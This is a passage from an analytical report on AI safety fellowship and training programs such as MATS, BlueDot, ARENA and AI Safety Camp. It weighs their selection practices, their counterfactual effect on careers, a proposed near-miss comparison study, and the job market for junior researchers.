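Reapplying also seems worthwhile. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that in summer 2026 streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of those who hadn't. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. People may have improved between attempts or learned how to fill in the form, or the weakest applicants may have given up after one rejection. MATS didn't record which cohort people had applied to before or how far they got, so the analysis can't separate these explanations.

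### Does MATS select for the right things?

Before the winter 2026 program, a critic argued that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of fellows finished the program unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Ryan Kidd, MATS's chief executive, said this did not match experience at MATS. He said fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, citing mentors' ratings, the jobs fellows got and their coding scores.

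The later analysis doesn't support either account of the trend. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, although the mentors changed and their standards may have too. Coding scores are poor evidence of quality if they don't predict how well people do. The ratings cover AI safety knowledge, but mentors who liked a fellow tended to score them highly on everything, so the ratings can't show whether that knowledge declined.

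Kidd accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that more and more mentors care mainly about whether someone can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. Kidd welcomes this and thinks mentors are right to want fellows who spend their time on experiments. Kidd added that many of the technical mentors the critic admired believe people can learn strategy on the job.

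The critic agreed that people can often learn strategy later, but was much more worried about recruiting people who don't care deeply about the danger. AI companies have the most money and offer some of the best-paid jobs in the world, so a program that selects for what they want could become a recruitment service for them. In all three cohorts, people with higher coding scores tended to get slightly lower ratings for commitment to MATS's mission, which is a hint of this problem. But the same distortion could explain this if weaker coders got in because they were unusually committed.

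A different objection came from a MATS mentor, who cared more about whether technical researchers wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works than whether they worried about extreme risks. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent poster session were shallow. Fellows' careers benefit most from results that are easy to show to an employer, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. The advice to publish early and often could make this problem worse.

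Not every MATS stream selects for quick experimental work. MATS says one summer 2026 stream, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, judged applicants roughly by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Kidd expects that mentors may start to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over some of the experimental work.

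## Do the programs launch careers or select people who would have had them anyway?

Many people who take these programs end up working in AI safety, but that alone doesn't show that the programs helped them, because programs look for applicants who are already able and motivated. If someone would have found the same job anyway, their success is a selection effect. A program's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

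In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 programs, including BlueDot, ARENA and MATS. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. The programs have mostly published counts of where participants ended up and participants' own opinions about why.

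### BlueDot's 2022 course

The most informative count covers the 342 people who were offered places on BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course. BlueDot estimated from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, its staff looked everyone up online, sent a survey and found that 123 (36%) were working on it more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

Of the 105, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot says it helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, although its conclusion counts all 20.

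The course cost about £150,000 in total, or £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20 whom BlueDot may have redirected. The lower figure is right only if the course caused all 105 careers, and the higher one leaves out any benefit from speeding up the other 85. If only 12 of the 20 would otherwise have done something else, the cost per person redirected rises to about £12,500.

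BlueDot looked up everyone in the group, so the result doesn't depend on who answered a survey. But in 2022 BlueDot did not know who was attending the sessions or doing the readings, so some of the 123 may have barely taken the course. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may also have drawn some of the 20 into the field without BlueDot's help. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that people take a course like this because they are already interested, so the organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps it caused.

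BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or explain how it counted them. The figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, and Dewi Erwan of BlueDot said in October 2026 that only two or three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. The 25% may cover only recent courses or people who finished, or it may include jobs outside AI safety. Until BlueDot explains it, the 2022 figures are better evidence, even though BlueDot has since rebuilt its courses.

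### ARENA's last-day survey

At the end of its eighth cohort, ARENA asked the 26 people who finished about their next steps. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had secured them before the bootcamp began. Another six were in hiring processes. ARENA says two of these processes resulted from the participants being at the bootcamp and calls them "counterfactual placements", though neither person had been hired yet.

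Of the rest, eight were applying for AI safety roles, five planned to apply later and one was moving towards a related field. Eight of the 26 already had experience in AI safety, so even a high placement rate a year later would be hard to attribute to five weeks of teaching.

The bootcamp may have had more effect on what people wanted to do. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. But people tend to be enthusiastic on the last day of a program they enjoyed, and only a later follow-up could show whether they acted on that enthusiasm.

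### What MATS alumni report

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work: 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which could mean anything from a funded project to a gap between jobs. The share among all alumni could range from about 36%, if nobody who didn't reply was doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

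Other counts suggest a figure in the upper part of that range. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, found a similar share across the whole group, a third of whom had been at MATS. Its author decided who counted as working in AI safety by looking quickly through the profiles, and called the results directional. The author also estimated that about 30 of the alumni worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

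Most MATS fellows probably stay in the field, but it is much less clear how many would have entered it without the program. When the 2024 survey asked about publications, 78% of those who answered thought that, without the program, they would "possibly" or "probably" not have produced theirs. MATS doesn't report the two answers separately, and "possibly" is weak evidence that the program made the difference. Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. A few alumni described drawbacks. One thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another said MATS had left them feeling out of place and less involved.

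In the survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have come without a stipend. The auditor took this as a sign of selection, since people willing to do unpaid research are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but these alumni answered after they knew how well MATS had gone. When MATS followed up on similar answers from an earlier survey, some people gave savings, a job they could return to, or the free housing and food as reasons.

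A question that MATS put to fellows at the start of its winter 2023–24 program is more useful. It asked what they would most likely be doing if MATS didn't exist:

- 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor;
- 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment;
- 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor;
- 13% said taking classes.

By their own account, roughly a third would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. For them, MATS changed the conditions of their work more than their field, by providing a mentor, colleagues and money.

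In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. They mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). According to the summary of these results, alumni name skills less often than connections and credentials, but that is true only if you add the other categories together. The employment figures have a worse problem, because all 11 respondents from one cohort are listed at AI safety organisations and 91% of the same people at frontier AI companies. The write-up also includes a warning that the respondents were mainly engaged and successful alumni.

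Ryan Kidd, replying to the audit, said that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and not only to place people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Getting a good researcher started a year early has value, but it is a smaller benefit than an 80% placement rate suggests, and the evidence for it is still alumni self-reports. Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, and that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

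### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor, is the only program in the audit that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Two directors of the assessment firm were alumni of the camp, but the assessors did try to separate people whose careers the camp had changed from those who would have had the same careers without it.

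The assessors looked at 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp project. The assessors then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the share would be four of 249, or 1.6%.

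The assessors settled on 5–10%, and put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. BlueDot's 20 redirected people are 5.8% of its 2022 group, which is within the same range. Both estimates deserve limited weight because they are rough, were made in different ways, and had no comparison group. Someone with no publications before the camp might well have published afterwards without it. Still, both suggest that an introductory program changes the direction of perhaps one participant in 15, while many more of its alumni go on to work in the field.

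### Comparing participants with near-misses

Programs could do better than this with records they already have. They score their applicants and turn many of them away, and the people just below the admission line should be much like the people just above it. The auditor proposed a method called regression discontinuity, which uses that similarity:

1. Choose an outcome before looking at any results, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
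2. Take the scores from a past round and find the admission line.
3. Look up what became of applicants on both sides of it, using public profiles and publications. The person doing this should ideally not know who got in.
4. Plot the outcome against the score, fit one trend for the rejected applicants and another for those admitted, and measure the gap between the two trends at the line.

Stronger applicants tend to do better with or without a program, so the share who go on to careers in AI safety should rise gradually with applicant strength. A sudden jump at the admission cutoff is the program's effect. If the trend among rejected applicants reaches 50% at the cutoff and the trend among admitted applicants starts at 62%, the program raised the chance of a career in AI safety by 12 percentage points for people near the cutoff.

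The method works best when small differences in score mean very little, which seems likely here. In one exercise, a senior researcher looked back at early impressions of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The main difficulty is sample size. If half of the applicants who narrowly missed a place ended up in the field, compared with 60% of those who narrowly got in, detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group, even in a simple comparison without the fitted trends. Comparing the roughly 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waiting list with its 60 lowest-ranked fellows would give a margin of error of around 18 percentage points either way, so the comparison could easily miss a useful effect. The auditor therefore suggested pooling several programs, which would give an average effect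 for the group but little information about any one program. BlueDot might have enough applicants for a study of its own.

MATS also has no single admission cutoff, because each stream ranks its own applicants. A fair study would probably compare the last person a stream accepted with the first person on its waiting list. Some of those who narrowly miss out get into another fellowship, or into MATS itself a few months later, so the study would partly be comparing MATS with its closest rivals. That would help someone choosing between fellowships, but it would understate the effect of MATS on someone with no other offer.

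Programs would also need a proper basis for using application data in this way, either applicants' consent or a documented legal justification.

### Objections from the programs

One commenter on the audit wanted MATS to admit some of its best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that AI may reach human level within a few years, so every cohort counts, and that a lottery could waste top mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers, and MATS can't make them work with people they don't want. He added that the most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

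These are good reasons not to run a lottery. As the auditor pointed out, they are weak objections to the near-miss study, because it uses decisions that mentors have already made. Most MATS cohorts finished long enough ago for their results to show. The study could also test Kidd's claim about speed by comparing how long people on each side of the line took to find their first job in the field.

A more serious objection came from someone who had worked on admissions for the ML4Good bootcamp. In a class of 15, they said, the program is mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the admissions cutoff would not include those three. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference to people who only just get in. Nobody has the data to settle this.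 Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that it would not exist without MATS. One case like that could outweigh many ordinary placements.

In response to the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a cost per outcome. The assessment also had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

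### Does the field need more junior researchers?

Even a perfect near-miss study would measure a program's effect only on its applicants. If a fellow gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the program has changed who works in the field without making the field bigger. This matters most where junior candidates are plentiful.

Jobs seem to be scarce relative to the number of fellowship graduates. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships that year. That is close to Erwan's figure for everyone already working full-time in the field, although people who do two fellowships may be counted twice. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Many jobs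 are never advertised, so this count is incomplete.

MATS heard much the same in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, so they hired those who needed the least supervision. Many also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Experienced people don't find it easy to enter the field either. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

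Erwan still describes talent as the bottleneck for AI safety. Both views can be right if the missing talent is mostly senior, or if the field needs people who will start new organisations. Founders don't take a job from anyone, and about 10% of MATS alumni have helped to start an organisation or research team.

Fellowships can also help employers without changing who enters the field. The people MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a strong reference from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship gives them three months of evidence about a candidate. Some interviewees wanted four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Those employers evidently see screening as a large part of a fellowship's purpose.

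### People who studied alone

Nobody appears to have published outcomes for people who only studied alone. Self-study has no admissions list that researchers could use to track people, and those who quit early leave no record. Those who succeed are easy to find, so success stories make self-study look better than it is.

The alumni data provide only weak evidence. Just 15% of the MATS profiles in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* listed an earlier AI safety fellowship, so most people seem to have reached MATS some other way. They may have come through a doctorate, a job or self-study, or through a course they didn't list, since people are less likely to list less competitive programs.

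Grants for independent study would be a better source of evidence on self-study. The assessment of AI Safety Camp found that one fund's grants to people building their skills averaged $53,000 a year, but its cost comparison assumed that every recipient became a researcher. Funders know whom they paid, so they could find out what happened to those people and to the applicants they narrowly turned down. Comparing the two groups would test self-study in a way that the fellowships have yet to test their own programs.
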